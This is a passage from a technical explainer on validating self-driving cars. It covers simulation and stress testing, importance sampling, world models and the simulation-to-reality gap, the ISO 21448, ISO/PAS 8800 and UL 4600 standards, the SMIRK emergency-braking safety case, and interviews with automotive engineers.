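Collecting examples of a rare case can take a very long time. Suppose one kind of surprise occurs once every 100 million miles. Tesla's 9 billion miles would yield about 90 examples if the triggers saved every one. Waymo's fleet, at 50 million miles per quarter, would encounter two a year. At that rate, Waymo would need nearly 200 years to match the number of large-vehicle examples that the density method found.

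## Producing rare cases in simulation

Developers can create rare cases in simulation instead of waiting two centuries for the fleet to collect enough examples. A simulator can put a wrong-way driver in front of the car thousands of times, at different speeds and in different light, without endangering anyone. How much this helps depends on whether the simulated events include the ones the car will meet and whether the software behaves in the simulator as it would on the road.

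### Why replaying a recording is not enough

In open-loop replay, the software receives recorded sensor data and proposes what to do at each moment, but its proposals don't change the recording. If a car cuts in and the software brakes where the original driver swerved, the next frame still shows the view from the swerving car. In closed-loop simulation, the software's decisions move the simulated car, the simulator calculates what the sensors would record from the new position, and other road users react.

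Developers need closed-loop simulation to judge a driving decision, because the quality of the decision depends on what happens next. Suppose a planner steers 10 centimetres too far left at every step. In replay, each new frame puts the car back on the original driver's path, so the error stays at 10 centimetres. In closed-loop simulation the errors add up, so the car is two metres off course after 20 steps. Replay also tests the software only in situations the original driver got into, as *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* points out, so it can't show whether the software recovers from its own mistakes.

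Developers can release a bad update if they only measure the planner's distance from the recorded path. *ContinualDrive* compared 12 updated versions of a planner with the original, and all 12 scored lower in closed loop, though some of the drops were small enough to be chance. A developer who checked only the distance would have approved six of the 12. In one case, the distance shrank by 1.5 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.53 to 0.45.

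Open-loop scores give some information about closed-loop performance. Across eight driving models in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026), an overall open-loop score gave nearly the same ranking as a closed-loop test (a rank correlation of 0.90). The part of the score that counts collisions had a correlation of only 0.45. Eight models are too few to estimate that correlation precisely, but a developer checking safety would want it to be much higher.

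### Searching for failures

Simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic unless something steers it toward trouble. Adaptive stress testing does this with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Lee (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, used it to find likely near-collisions in a prototype collision-avoidance system for aircraft. For a car, it could work like this:

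1. The simulator starts an ordinary scene, such as a car approaching a crosswalk.
2. At each moment, the search program picks small disturbances. A pedestrian walks a little faster, or a sensor reports a slightly wrong position.
3. The program gets a reward if the run ends in a collision and a penalty for each unlikely disturbance.
4. Over many runs, it learns to pick the likeliest disturbances that still cause a collision.

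If the disturbances x₁, x₂ and so on are independent, the program looks for the failure with the highest value of

Σ log p(xₜ)

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t. Suppose one collision needs a single sensor error with a probability of 1 in 1,000, and another needs three odd movements with a probability of 1 in 20 each, or 1 in 8,000 together. The search should settle on the sensor error.

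*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) extended the method to cars and found that deep reinforcement learning uncovered failures that were more likely to occur than those from an older tree search, and used less computation. Lee also describes a variant that searches for cases where one system fails and another does not. A developer could use it to compare a new release with the old one and find failures that the update introduced.

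Without guidance, the search tends to produce crashes that no driver could avoid and to find the same kind repeatedly, according to Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*. For example, the search is rewarded for a crash in which a pedestrian jumps in front of the car, but that crash gives engineers nothing to fix. Corso and colleagues built knowledge about driving into the search, which then found a wider range of failures.

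Kodiak, a self-driving truck company, uses a tool called BreakPoint to add realistic errors to the signals that pass between parts of its software and search for errors that lead to a collision. Smith reports on Kodiak's behalf in *Quantifying Safety Knowns and Unknowns* that the tool took minutes to find a fault that could make the perception software misjudge the speed of stalled vehicles. Kodiak estimates that this would happen once in tens of thousands of miles of real driving. A few test trucks would rarely encounter such a fault, but a fleet of Waymo's size drives more than 500,000 miles a day and would probably encounter one without searching for it.

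Scenarios chosen because they expose failures are not a sample of ordinary driving, so a list of failures found this way doesn't show how often they would happen. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) make this point in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, a review of 235 studies.

### Sampling danger more often

Importance sampling gets around this problem. The simulator makes dangerous events more frequent than they really are, and the developer then gives each crash a smaller weight to compensate:

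crash rate ≈ (1/n) × Σ cᵢ × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here n is the number of tests, and cᵢ is 1 if test i ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. The events in that test have probability p(xᵢ) in real traffic and q(xᵢ) in the simulator.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once in 10,000 trips, and the tested car crashes in 10% of those cases and never otherwise. The true rate is one crash in 100,000 trips. A simulator that puts the cut-in into half of its trips produces about 50 crashes in 1,000 trips. Each crash is weighted by the cut-in's real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00001, which matches the true rate. Without the added cut-ins, 50 crashes would take about 5 million trips.

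The method is unreliable if the developer misjudges where the danger lies. If the car also crashed once during the 500 trips without a cut-in, that crash would have a weight of about 2 and raise the estimate 200-fold. If 99% of the trips had a cut-in, the same crash would have a weight of about 100. If every trip had a cut-in, such a crash could never occur in the tests, and the estimate would omit it without any warning. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI* therefore recommends always drawing some of the tests from ordinary conditions.

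In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole streams of traffic. They got around the curse of rarity by training only on the steps that involved danger and discarding the other 99.3%. To show that this works, they rewarded a network for using the eight vehicles nearest the tested car to cause crashes. The network learned to do so, but learned nothing when trained on all the data. In one run, three cars closed in on the tested car from different sides, which real drivers are unlikely to do.

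To measure crash rates, the team used subtler traffic. All vehicles drive normally, except that at critical moments one of them makes a dangerous move with a probability the network has learned. The simulator has the probability of each move in both recorded and simulated traffic, so it can calculate the weight of every crash. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

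| Test | Normal traffic | Learned traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m, simulated | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km, simulated | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| German roundabout, simulated | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

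On the short highway, crashes were 20,000 times as frequent in the learned traffic as in normal traffic, but testing was only 2,100 times faster. Reaching the required precision took about 290 crashes in the learned traffic, compared with about 30 in normal traffic, because a few crashes with large weights can dominate the result.

The evidence for the simulated speed-up is strong, because the team also ran 234 million tests in normal traffic and the weighted crash rates agreed with them, including the rates for different types of crash. In the track tests, a real car drove on an empty track while software added virtual traffic around it. Those results have no similar check, because nobody can drive a real car through 25 million tests. The test counts also leave out the work of training the simulated traffic, although the team reused that traffic for a second driving model and again needed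 about a thousand times fewer tests.

All of this concerns how vehicles move and how roads are shaped. Feng and colleagues did not vary conditions such as weather, though they suggest that others could add them. Their crash rate is also for simulated traffic, so it is only as accurate as the model of how people drive.

### Driving by the network's view

Many failures start earlier, when perception misreads the scene. *A-Eye* (Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk, 2022) describes a rig at the University of Wuppertal for finding these failures. Two people, each with a steering wheel and pedals, control the same car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The semantic driver sees only the speed, the traffic light and the output of a segmentation network, which colours every pixel by class (road, car, pedestrian and so on). The safety driver sees the normal picture and can take over at any time,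 like a driving instructor. When the safety driver takes over, the rig saves the last three seconds as a possible corner case.

Because a person is driving, a dangerous move usually means that the network's picture was wrong. If the network took a pedestrian in a yellow raincoat for a traffic sign, the semantic driver would see a sign and keep going, and the safety driver, who can see the pedestrian, would brake. The test could find this error without anyone listing yellow raincoats in advance, but the simulator would have to contain one.

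To get failures quickly, the team stopped training the network early. The safety driver then intervened every 3.34 kilometres on average. The team collected 50 corner cases involving pedestrians and used their 1,500 frames to replace 1,500 of the 5,100 frames in a training set. This also put more pedestrians into the training data, so the team made another set with about as many pedestrian pixels but no corner cases. They fully trained a network on each of the three sets and tested the networks on 21 new corner cases and 21 ordinary scenes. The scores are the overlap between predicted and true pedestrian areas, averaged over five experiments.

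| Training data | Corner cases | Ordinary scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46.0% | 49.4% |
| More pedestrians | 54.0% | 55.9% |
| Corner cases | 56.8% | 53.8% |

Retraining on the corner cases raised the score on similar cases by almost 11 points, but retraining on a set with more pedestrians raised it by 8. The corner cases themselves therefore added about 3 points, and they lowered the score on ordinary scenes by 2 points compared with the set that had more pedestrians. All the scenes came from one simulator in good weather, so the experiment supports the selection method more than any claim about real streets. The drivers also learned to ignore small patches that the network wrongly marked as people or vehicles, so the rig probably misses some false detections that would make an automated car brake.

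### World models

CARLA contains only what its programmers and users have built. A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings how scenes look and change, and generates the next moment from the current one and the car's action. Waymo (2026) announced its World Model in February. It is based on Genie 3, a general model from Google DeepMind trained on a large, varied collection of videos, and it generates both camera and lidar data. Engineers can change what the car does, rearrange the road and the other road users, or describe a scene in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado, a flooded cul-de-sac with floating furniture, an elephant and a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex. The model can also turn an ordinary dashcam video into the data that Waymo's sensors would have recorded.

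Waymo calls the output hyper-realistic, but its announcement has only example clips and no measurement of realism. No independent test appears to exist. One possible test is to compare how a driving model trained only on real recordings perceives and plans on real and artificial views of the same places. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) did this for its own, simpler method of rendering new views.

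Realistic images are poor evidence that a world model is a good test. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, compared two driving world models and found that the one with better images was worse at following the actions it was given. If the car brakes but the generated world continues as though it had not, the test result is meaningless. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) adds that a visually perfect video can be physically impossible, and that a model with good open-loop scores can drift badly in closed loop.

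Oefinger and colleagues propose five levels of evidence, ranging from a simulated world that looks plausible to measurements showing that good results in the simulator go with good results in reality. Example clips belong to the lowest level, which on their scale supports no conclusion about safety.

### Simulated and real results side by side

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares the same tests in simulation and in reality, using a small model car on indoor tracks. It also includes two mixtures of simulation and reality. In one, the real car moved but received only simulated sensor data. In the other, called mixed reality, software added virtual objects to the real sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car hitting an obstacle or leaving the track.

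| Software and track | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

Simulation produced failures that didn't occur in reality in the first row, and missed real failures in the next two. When the team gave the modular software the true positions of the obstacles, all its runs succeeded, both in simulation and in reality. Its real failures therefore came from perception, and simulation missed them because its sensor data was too clean. These are few runs with a toy-sized car, so the rates mean little for a robotaxi. But they show that simulation can produce too many failures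 as well as too few, so a developer can't correct for the gap by assuming that simulation is always too easy.

The size of the gap between simulation and reality is still hard to determine for full-sized cars. Of the 235 studies in the 2026 review by Lambertenghi and colleagues, 179 tried to reduce the gap, but only 61 measured more than one of its possible effects (on sensor data, the software's behavior, the car's motion and safety outcomes). Making images more realistic may not change a test's result, while a small timing error can turn a pass into a crash.

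Generative models can make simulated images more useful for training. In *NeuralSRender* (2026), a detector trained on raw CARLA video reached an average precision of 35.1% on real images, where a box counted as correct if it overlapped the object by at least half. Average precision rose to 40.6% when the detector was trained on the same scenes after a generative model had made them look more realistic.

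### Training on generated rare cases

The clearest success is in detecting trucks carrying trees. In the tests of *M4World* (2026), a detector trained on 50,000 real clips found only 1.0% of these trucks. Adding 500 generated clips raised this to 69.7% and hardly changed the detector's score on regular scenes (66.7% before, 66.8% after). *M4World* had first adapted its generator using a few real clips of the rare case. A developer can thus turn a handful of recordings into useful training data, but must first identify the rare case.

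Overall gains are smaller. Zeng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Driving World Model as Synthetic Data Generator for Perception Tasks*, found that earlier studies had trained their models on synthetic data and then on real data, for twice as long in total as the real-data models used for comparison. When the real-data model trained equally long, its average precision on nuScenes was 38.4%, higher than any of the five earlier methods (35.4% to 38.1%). Their own method, which inserts new objects into real videos, reached 38.7% with 420 such samples. These scores cover all objects, so they could hide a larger gain on rare ones.

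The chipmaker NVIDIA's *Cosmos-Drive-Dreams* (2025) also reports gains in detection and driving, especially in difficult scenes, even when the real dataset is large. *OpenLongTail* (2026) trains driving models on generated rare events and tests them in closed-loop simulation. This measures the right kind of behavior, but improvements in simulation still need to be confirmed on the road. *Latent World Models for Automated Driving* (2026) warns that generators can produce implausible dangers or repeat a narrow set of corner cases, so better results on generated data may not make real driving safer.

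### Events that nobody recorded

Waymo says that closed-loop simulation lets it discover and test some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them on the road. However, a generator trained on recorded driving may lack the same events that the recordings lack. According to TTNews, a Waymo spokeswoman acknowledged this limitation in older simulators, which she called "constrained by the on-road data they collect", but said the new model can explore situations the fleet has never observed.

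Genie 3 partly answers the objection because it was trained on videos that cover far more than Waymo's streets. But Waymo created its strangest scenes by describing them in words, so someone had to think of each one first, including the elephant. Ordinary videos also contain no lidar data, so Waymo trained the model further to produce it. If Waymo's cars have never scanned an elephant, the model's lidar scan of one is an extrapolation. Converting dashcam videos is a more promising way to find unexpected cases, because other people's cameras record events that the fleet has not encountered and the engineers did not anticipate.

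Oefinger and colleagues note another weakness of most world models. The models learn from what drivers did, so their predictions are least reliable when the car makes a manoeuvre that drivers rarely make. A developer would want to test such manoeuvres, for example a hard swerve around a wrong-way driver.

Simulation is therefore better at finding new combinations of known things than at finding unknown things. A search can try thousands of timings for a cut-in and find one that nobody would have written down. But it can find the yellow raincoat only if the generator varies clothing. If the generated people in the rain all wear dark coats, as they may in the generator's training videos, the car will pass every test without encountering a yellow one. Kodiak's speed error is an example of a fault that was first found in simulation. In their accounts, neither Kodiak nor Waymo reports how many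 later failures on the road had already appeared in the simulator.

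## Standards for training data, a worked safety case and interviews with engineers

After checking labels, measuring coverage and running simulations, a developer still has to decide whether the results justify a release. Three industry standards are relevant to that decision. ISO 21448 deals with cars that are dangerous even when nothing in them is broken. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles, including its training data. UL 4600 calls for a written argument that the whole vehicle is safe.

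### The four areas of ISO 21448

ISO 26262, the car industry's older safety standard, concerns harm from malfunctions, such as a failed sensor or a software bug. But a perception model that mistakes a pedestrian for a traffic sign may be working as its engineers built it. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such failures. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace them to incomplete requirements and to technical limits such as a sensor's range. A failure may not appear until a "triggering condition", which could be a yellow raincoat, sets it off.

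The standard sorts scenarios into four areas, as *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes. The sorting depends on whether the developer knows about a scenario and whether the car is safe in it. For the raincoat, the areas could look like this:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Tests have confirmed that the car stops for a dark coat | Tests have shown that the car takes a yellow coat for a sign |
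| Unknown | The car would stop for a silver coat, but nobody has tried | The car would take a yellow coat for a sign, but nobody has noticed |

Engineers can fix the known hazardous scenarios and test the fix. They have to find the unknown ones by driving, simulating or searching recordings. The aim is to shrink the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is no longer unreasonable.

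The Good-Turing estimate gives a rough idea of how often a car will encounter hazards from the unknown area, even though nobody can list them. Suppose a million miles of test driving produced 40 hazardous events, and 10 of them were each the only one of their kind. About a quarter of future hazardous events, or 10 per million miles, would then be of kinds not seen in testing, and these would remain even if the engineers fixed every known kind.

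ISO 21448 gives no number for deciding whether 10 is too many. It takes its definition of unreasonable risk from ISO 26262, which calls a risk unreasonable if it is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". The developer has to turn that definition into a limit.

### What ISO/PAS 8800 asks of a dataset

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both of these standards to AI, according to *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). (A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard.) *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving*, by Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm, describes its life cycle for datasets:

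1. Requirements: the developer writes down what the data must contain, given the ODD and the safety requirements for the model.
2. Design: engineers choose sensors, places to record and the mix of real and synthetic data.
3. Implementation: they collect or generate the data and label it.
4. Verification: they check the data against the written requirements.
5. Validation: they check that the data is good enough for its intended use.
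6. Maintenance: they update it as roads, sensors and the model change.

Verification and validation can give opposite results. If the only requirement is 10,000 labelled images, 10,000 labelled images of empty streets in sunshine pass verification, but they should fail validation for any car that has to drive among pedestrians.

During the first three steps, the developer also looks for ways the data could cause harm. One method Abbaspour and colleagues recommend is HAZOP, in which reviewers apply words such as "no", "less" and "wrong" to each part of the plan. A reviewer applying "no" might ask what happens if the data has no pedestrians at night, and one applying "wrong" might ask what happens if road workers have the wrong label. The method is systematic, but people have to supply the answers, so, like any list of conditions, it can miss what they don't think of.

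The specification also names nine properties of a safe dataset:

| Property | What the developer has to show |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The labels are right, within a measured error |
| Completeness | The data covers the conditions it should cover |
| Correctness | The recordings match what was really there |
| Independence | Training data has not leaked into the test set |
| Integrity | Storage and processing have not damaged the data |
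| Representativeness | Conditions occur in suitable proportions for the ODD |
| Temporality | The data is not out of date |
| Traceability | Someone can reconstruct where the data came from and how the team used it |
| Verifiability | Someone can check the claims objectively |

Abbaspour and colleagues looked for evidence of these properties in the papers describing KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo's public dataset. All three papers had explicit evidence of correctness, integrity, traceability and verifiability, but only partial evidence of accuracy, completeness and representativeness. The KITTI paper had partial evidence of independence, and the other two had none. The lack of evidence for nuScenes fits the finding that most of its test samples lie within a few metres of a training sample. A developer worried about corner cases would care less about the four best-documented properties, which mostly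 concern calibration and record-keeping, than about the others.

ISO/PAS 8800 sets out what a developer has to achieve but leaves the methods open. According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, the standard calls for synthetic corner cases to expose gaps in the data and the model. But it has no fixed way to measure or verify the result, so two companies could both follow it and have very different amounts of rain in their training data.

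### UL 4600 and the total risk

UL 4600 centres on a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, with evidence for each step. A claim such as "the car detects pedestrians in rain" might rest on a test result, which rests on a further claim that the test set contains enough correctly labelled rainy scenes.

Koopman, who also led the drafting of UL 4600, and Widen point out that the standards treat risk differently. Under ISO 26262, companies usually examine hazards one at a time and check that none poses an unreasonable risk. UL 4600 addresses the risk of the whole vehicle and strongly recommends adding up the separate risks. Adding them up matters a lot when there is a heavy tail of rare hazards. Suppose a car has 1,000 kinds of hazard, each causing one death per 10 billion miles. Each looks tolerable by itself, but together they cause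 one death per 10 million miles, about nine times the American average in RAND's report.

The standard leaves the definition of "safe" to whoever writes the safety case. Its long lists of things to consider should make it harder to overlook something, but a company can still set itself a weak goal and meet it.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a driverless car has to enforce its own operating limits. A pilot can decide not to take off in a storm, but a robotaxi must recognize by itself that snow has started to fall. If the ODD excludes snow, a dataset drawn only from conditions inside the ODD cannot be used to test whether the car would notice that snow had taken it outside those limits.

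### Which of these rules are binding

These documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. For example, a carmaker can require a supplier to follow ISO 21448. A company may also follow a standard partly to defend itself in court.

American federal law does not require a test of a car's training data before sale. Koopman and Widen describe the federal motor vehicle standards as tests of specific features, mostly of conventional vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can also act against a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, typically after a pattern of incidents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) adds that the agency requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. These powers concern how vehicles behave, so the agency learns of bad training data only through its effects.

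The oldest UN rule on automated driving, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, dates from 2021. Approval depends on tests of the vehicle and an assessment of the manufacturer's safety documents. The regulation has no separate requirements for training data, although an assessor may ask about it. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles take a similar approach.

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act requires the training, validation and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* states that the Act treats many driving components as high-risk, but Article 2 exempts AI in products under EU vehicle-approval law from most of the Act, including Article 10. The European Commission must instead take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules, so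 they will apply to carmakers only as far as those rules adopt them.

No published study appears to have compared the crash records of vehicles developed with and without these standards. Such a comparison would be hard to do well because companies that follow standards closely probably differ in other ways too. The standards reflect what experts think a developer should show, and the case that they improve safety rests on reasoning.

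### From a safety goal to 10,000 images

Abbaspour and colleagues try to fill in the details that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open. Their framework links each dataset requirement upward to a requirement for the AI system and downward to a measurement and a test result. They give three example requirements:

- The real-world test set must contain at least 2,200 frames.
- The training and validation sets for segmentation must contain at least 10,000 images, all of them fully labelled.
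- The data must include labelled pedestrians who are no more than 70% hidden.

The paper does not state the safety goal from which these requirements derive. For the third requirement, a plausible goal is that the car must not hit a pedestrian who steps out from behind an obstacle. The AI system could then be required to detect partly hidden pedestrians early enough to brake. The dataset requirement follows from that. The measure is how much of each pedestrian is hidden, and the evidence is a record of which samples pass.

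The tests check values on either side of the limit. A pedestrian who is 69.9% hidden passes, and one who is 70.1% hidden fails. A sample at exactly 70% also fails if the annotator worked out the share incorrectly. In the image-count test, a set of 11,000 images passes if all of them are labelled but fails if only 9,500 are. A set of 9,000 images also fails. These examples are made up, so they show only that the checking procedure works as intended.

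The thresholds are harder to defend. Reviewers are supposed to make sure that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the ODD, but the paper gives no calculation to support that number. By the 3/n bound, 10,000 independent images would probably include any condition that occurs in at least one image in 3,300, but frames from the same drive are not independent.

The 70% limit has a different problem, which is that a dataset of only fully visible pedestrians satisfies it, because none of them is more than 70% hidden. For safety, the requirement would need to set a minimum number of pedestrians who are, say, between 50% and 70% hidden. It would also need to address cases such as a child who is 80% hidden, since the car should brake for that child too.

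A developer could derive such a minimum from a performance target. By the 3/n bound, the developer would need about 300 independent examples without a miss to show that a detector misses fewer than 1% of half-hidden pedestrians. The developer would still have to justify the 1% target, which depends on how often the car meets such pedestrians and how many chances it has to detect each one before it must brake.

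### SMIRK, a complete safety case for a small system

Companies rarely publish their safety cases in full. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a simulator. SMIRK assists a human driver rather than driving the car itself. The code, data and all the safety evidence are public, so outsiders can check how each claim connects to the data.

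SMIRK works in four steps:

1. Radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds.
2. A camera-based detector, trained on synthetic images, decides whether the object is a pedestrian.
3. An anomaly detector compares that part of the image with the training data and rejects anything too unfamiliar.
4. If the object passes both checks and a few simple rules, the car brakes.

The third step is meant to prevent "ghost braking", where the car brakes hard for something like a traffic cone. A driver can still brake if SMIRK misses a pedestrian but can do little about sudden, unexpected braking.

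The team kept the operational design domain (ODD) as small as possible. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who walks or runs in a straight line. Even so, the safety case needed 34 documents, datasets and other items. The safety case follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for machine learning.

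### SMIRK's data requirements

Borg and colleagues wrote 20 requirements for the data, in four groups: relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. Readers can trace one of them from the safety goal to the evidence.

| Step | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety goal | Brake if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent |
| Requirement for the model | Find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres |
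| Requirement for the data | Include crossing pedestrians at all distances from 10 to 100 metres |
| How the team met it | Scripts start crossings at 10, 20, 30 metres and so on, up to 100 |
| Evidence | A chart of the distances in the finished dataset |

Some of the numbers come from physics. At 70 km/h a car covers 78 metres in four seconds, which fits the 80-metre limit, and the team checked the four seconds against braking distances. The 93% comes from an example in the AMLAS guide. The team adapted several other limits from earlier papers and tested whether SMIRK could meet them. The tests show that 93% is achievable, but not that missing 7% of pedestrians is safe enough.

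The simulator had eight human figures: six adults in casual or office clothes, a boy and a male road worker. Each appeared in 616 scenarios with different speeds, directions and distances, for a total of 4,928. Another 100 scenarios showed spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, which the car should not brake for. The simulator produced the labels, so no figures were missed through human annotation error.

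The "complete" group requires images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD. The team could meet this requirement because it took the ODD's pedestrian types from the simulator's catalogue. SMIRK is also required to recognize pedestrians whatever they look like, and eight pedestrian figures are weak evidence that it can.

Balance also took a decision, since the right proportions depend on what the data should represent. The team compared its figures with Swedish statistics:

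| Group | Population | Pedestrian accidents | Fatal accidents | SMIRK's data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | 23% | 27% | 12% | 12.5% |
| Men | 39% | 31% | 57% | 50% |
| Women | 38% | 42% | 31% | 37.5% |

Borg and colleagues started from fatal accidents and then raised the share of women to avoid a bias against them. Starting from all accidents would have more than doubled the share of children. Both starting points are defensible, and either could be called "balanced".

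To verify the data, the team reviewed the scripts, inspected samples by hand and ran automatic checks on image sizes, distances, box shapes and colours. Reviewers from the partner organizations read the data requirements separately, then formally inspected them together.

### What SMIRK's results show

The developers trained the detector on three of the eight figures. Engineers who had not worked on the model then tested it on three others: a woman in office clothes, the boy and the road worker. These are the results for that test:

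| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | At most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

(The first row understates the detector somewhat, because the paper divides by all images, including those without a pedestrian. With the anomaly detector, the system found 98.0% of the pedestrians within 80 metres.)

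Without the anomaly detector, SMIRK had too many false alarms. Adding the detector solved that problem but raised the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927. Borg and colleagues conclude that the complete system meets every requirement, but their paper is inconsistent about the last one. The written requirement allows two or more misses in at most 1% of sequences, while the results use a limit of 3%. The system's rate was 2.3%, so it meets only the looser limit.

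The averages also hide a problem with the road worker. Borg and colleagues single out children as the hardest group, but most of the missed children were more than 80 metres away, where the requirements do not apply. The road worker was the only man in this test, so the separate figures for men show how often the system missed him. The detector alone missed him in 54 images, and adding the anomaly detector raised the number to 2,600. In nearly all of those, he was within 50 metres of the car. The system missed him in more than 8% of the images at that distance, which exceeds SMIRK's own 7% limit.

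A likely reason is that none of the three training figures wore work clothes, so the anomaly detector treated his as unfamiliar. Koopman's team found a similar problem with yellow clothing, but here the mistake came from a component meant to make the system safer. SMIRK also keeps rejecting any object it has rejected once, so a mistake in a single frame could stop the car from braking for that person at all.

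The tests of the whole system did not reveal this. The team reduced 2,430 combinations of conditions to 25 pedestrian scenarios that together contain every pair of values. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25 and avoided a collision in 23. In the other two, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. The road worker appeared in four of the scenarios and in four variants with slightly altered numbers, and SMIRK braked every time. But even if SMIRK had a 9% chance of rejecting him in each run, it would complete eight runs without a failure almost half the time.

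### What Borg and colleagues declined to claim

Borg and colleagues argue that the learned component is safe within SMIRK's ODD, but they state that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle and accept no responsibility if someone does. They have not systematically worked out how the safety case would carry over to a real car, but they expect the parts on data and deployment to change most.

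Nothing appears in SMIRK's simulated scenes unless a script puts it there. A real road has mailboxes, dogs, shadows and road signs, which help a model learn what a pedestrian is not. In SMIRK's training data, less than 2% of the images had no pedestrian, and the only objects other than pedestrians were cylinders. The team found that it needed the cylinders to teach the detector to tell a person from a simple shape. It considers it an open question how to specify such negative examples in synthetic data.

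The industrial partners were also very reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the team removed most traces of which partner had contributed what. That reluctance may help explain why complete safety cases for cars on the road are so hard to find. Removing the attributions also made this safety case harder to check.

### Interviews with engineers

Interviews give some idea of ordinary practice, whereas a safety case describes the work of a team that had decided to document everything. For *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues interviewed 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry. They held seven sessions between December 2021 and April 2022. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) uses the same interviews, so the two papers are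 not independent evidence.

Two newer papers also share one set of interviews, conducted in 2024 and 2025 with 20 people from six companies and four research organizations in Europe, including the UK. *RE for AI in Practice* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) covers the instructions that companies give to annotators. *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues, 2025) covers the resulting errors. Several of the same researchers worked on the Swedish study.

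Both research groups chose interviewees for their expertise, partly through existing contacts. The interviewees' accounts are good evidence that a problem exists in some companies, but they don't reliably show how common it is. Neither group identifies a robotaxi operator among the companies.

### Specifying the data

Some of the engineers in the Swedish study receive requirements that no dataset could satisfy. One described customers who ask that the system "never miss a single pedestrian, ever", and said the work is then to break this down into something feasible for each component. Another writes documents that state how much data the team needs and how it should be distributed. A third said the team repeatedly labels some data, trains a model, checks its accuracy for each class and collects more of whatever is lacking.

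This last approach is sensible, but it reverses the order in ISO/PAS 8800, where the requirements come first. One safety engineer said the team may also restrict the ODD when tests reveal a triggering condition the car cannot handle. That removes the hazard as long as the car can detect when the restriction applies.

Heyn and colleagues also held a workshop where 25 people voted on which problems mattered most. As a concern about data quality, variety got about five votes and correctness about two, too few for the ranking to mean much. The engineers' explanation is more informative than the vote. They could not say how to measure variety, and one asked how to know whether a dataset has "enough variety" of children, as well as enough children. Coverage scores can measure this only after someone has decided which differences between children matter.

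### Instructing the annotators

The engineers in Sweden worried more about whether labels were consistent than about whether boxes were exact. One said that hundreds of annotators had interpreted the same instructions differently, so the same type of object was given different classes in different images. A box that was two pixels off was a smaller problem. Label audits of KITTI found many badly placed boxes, but these were off by much more than two pixels.

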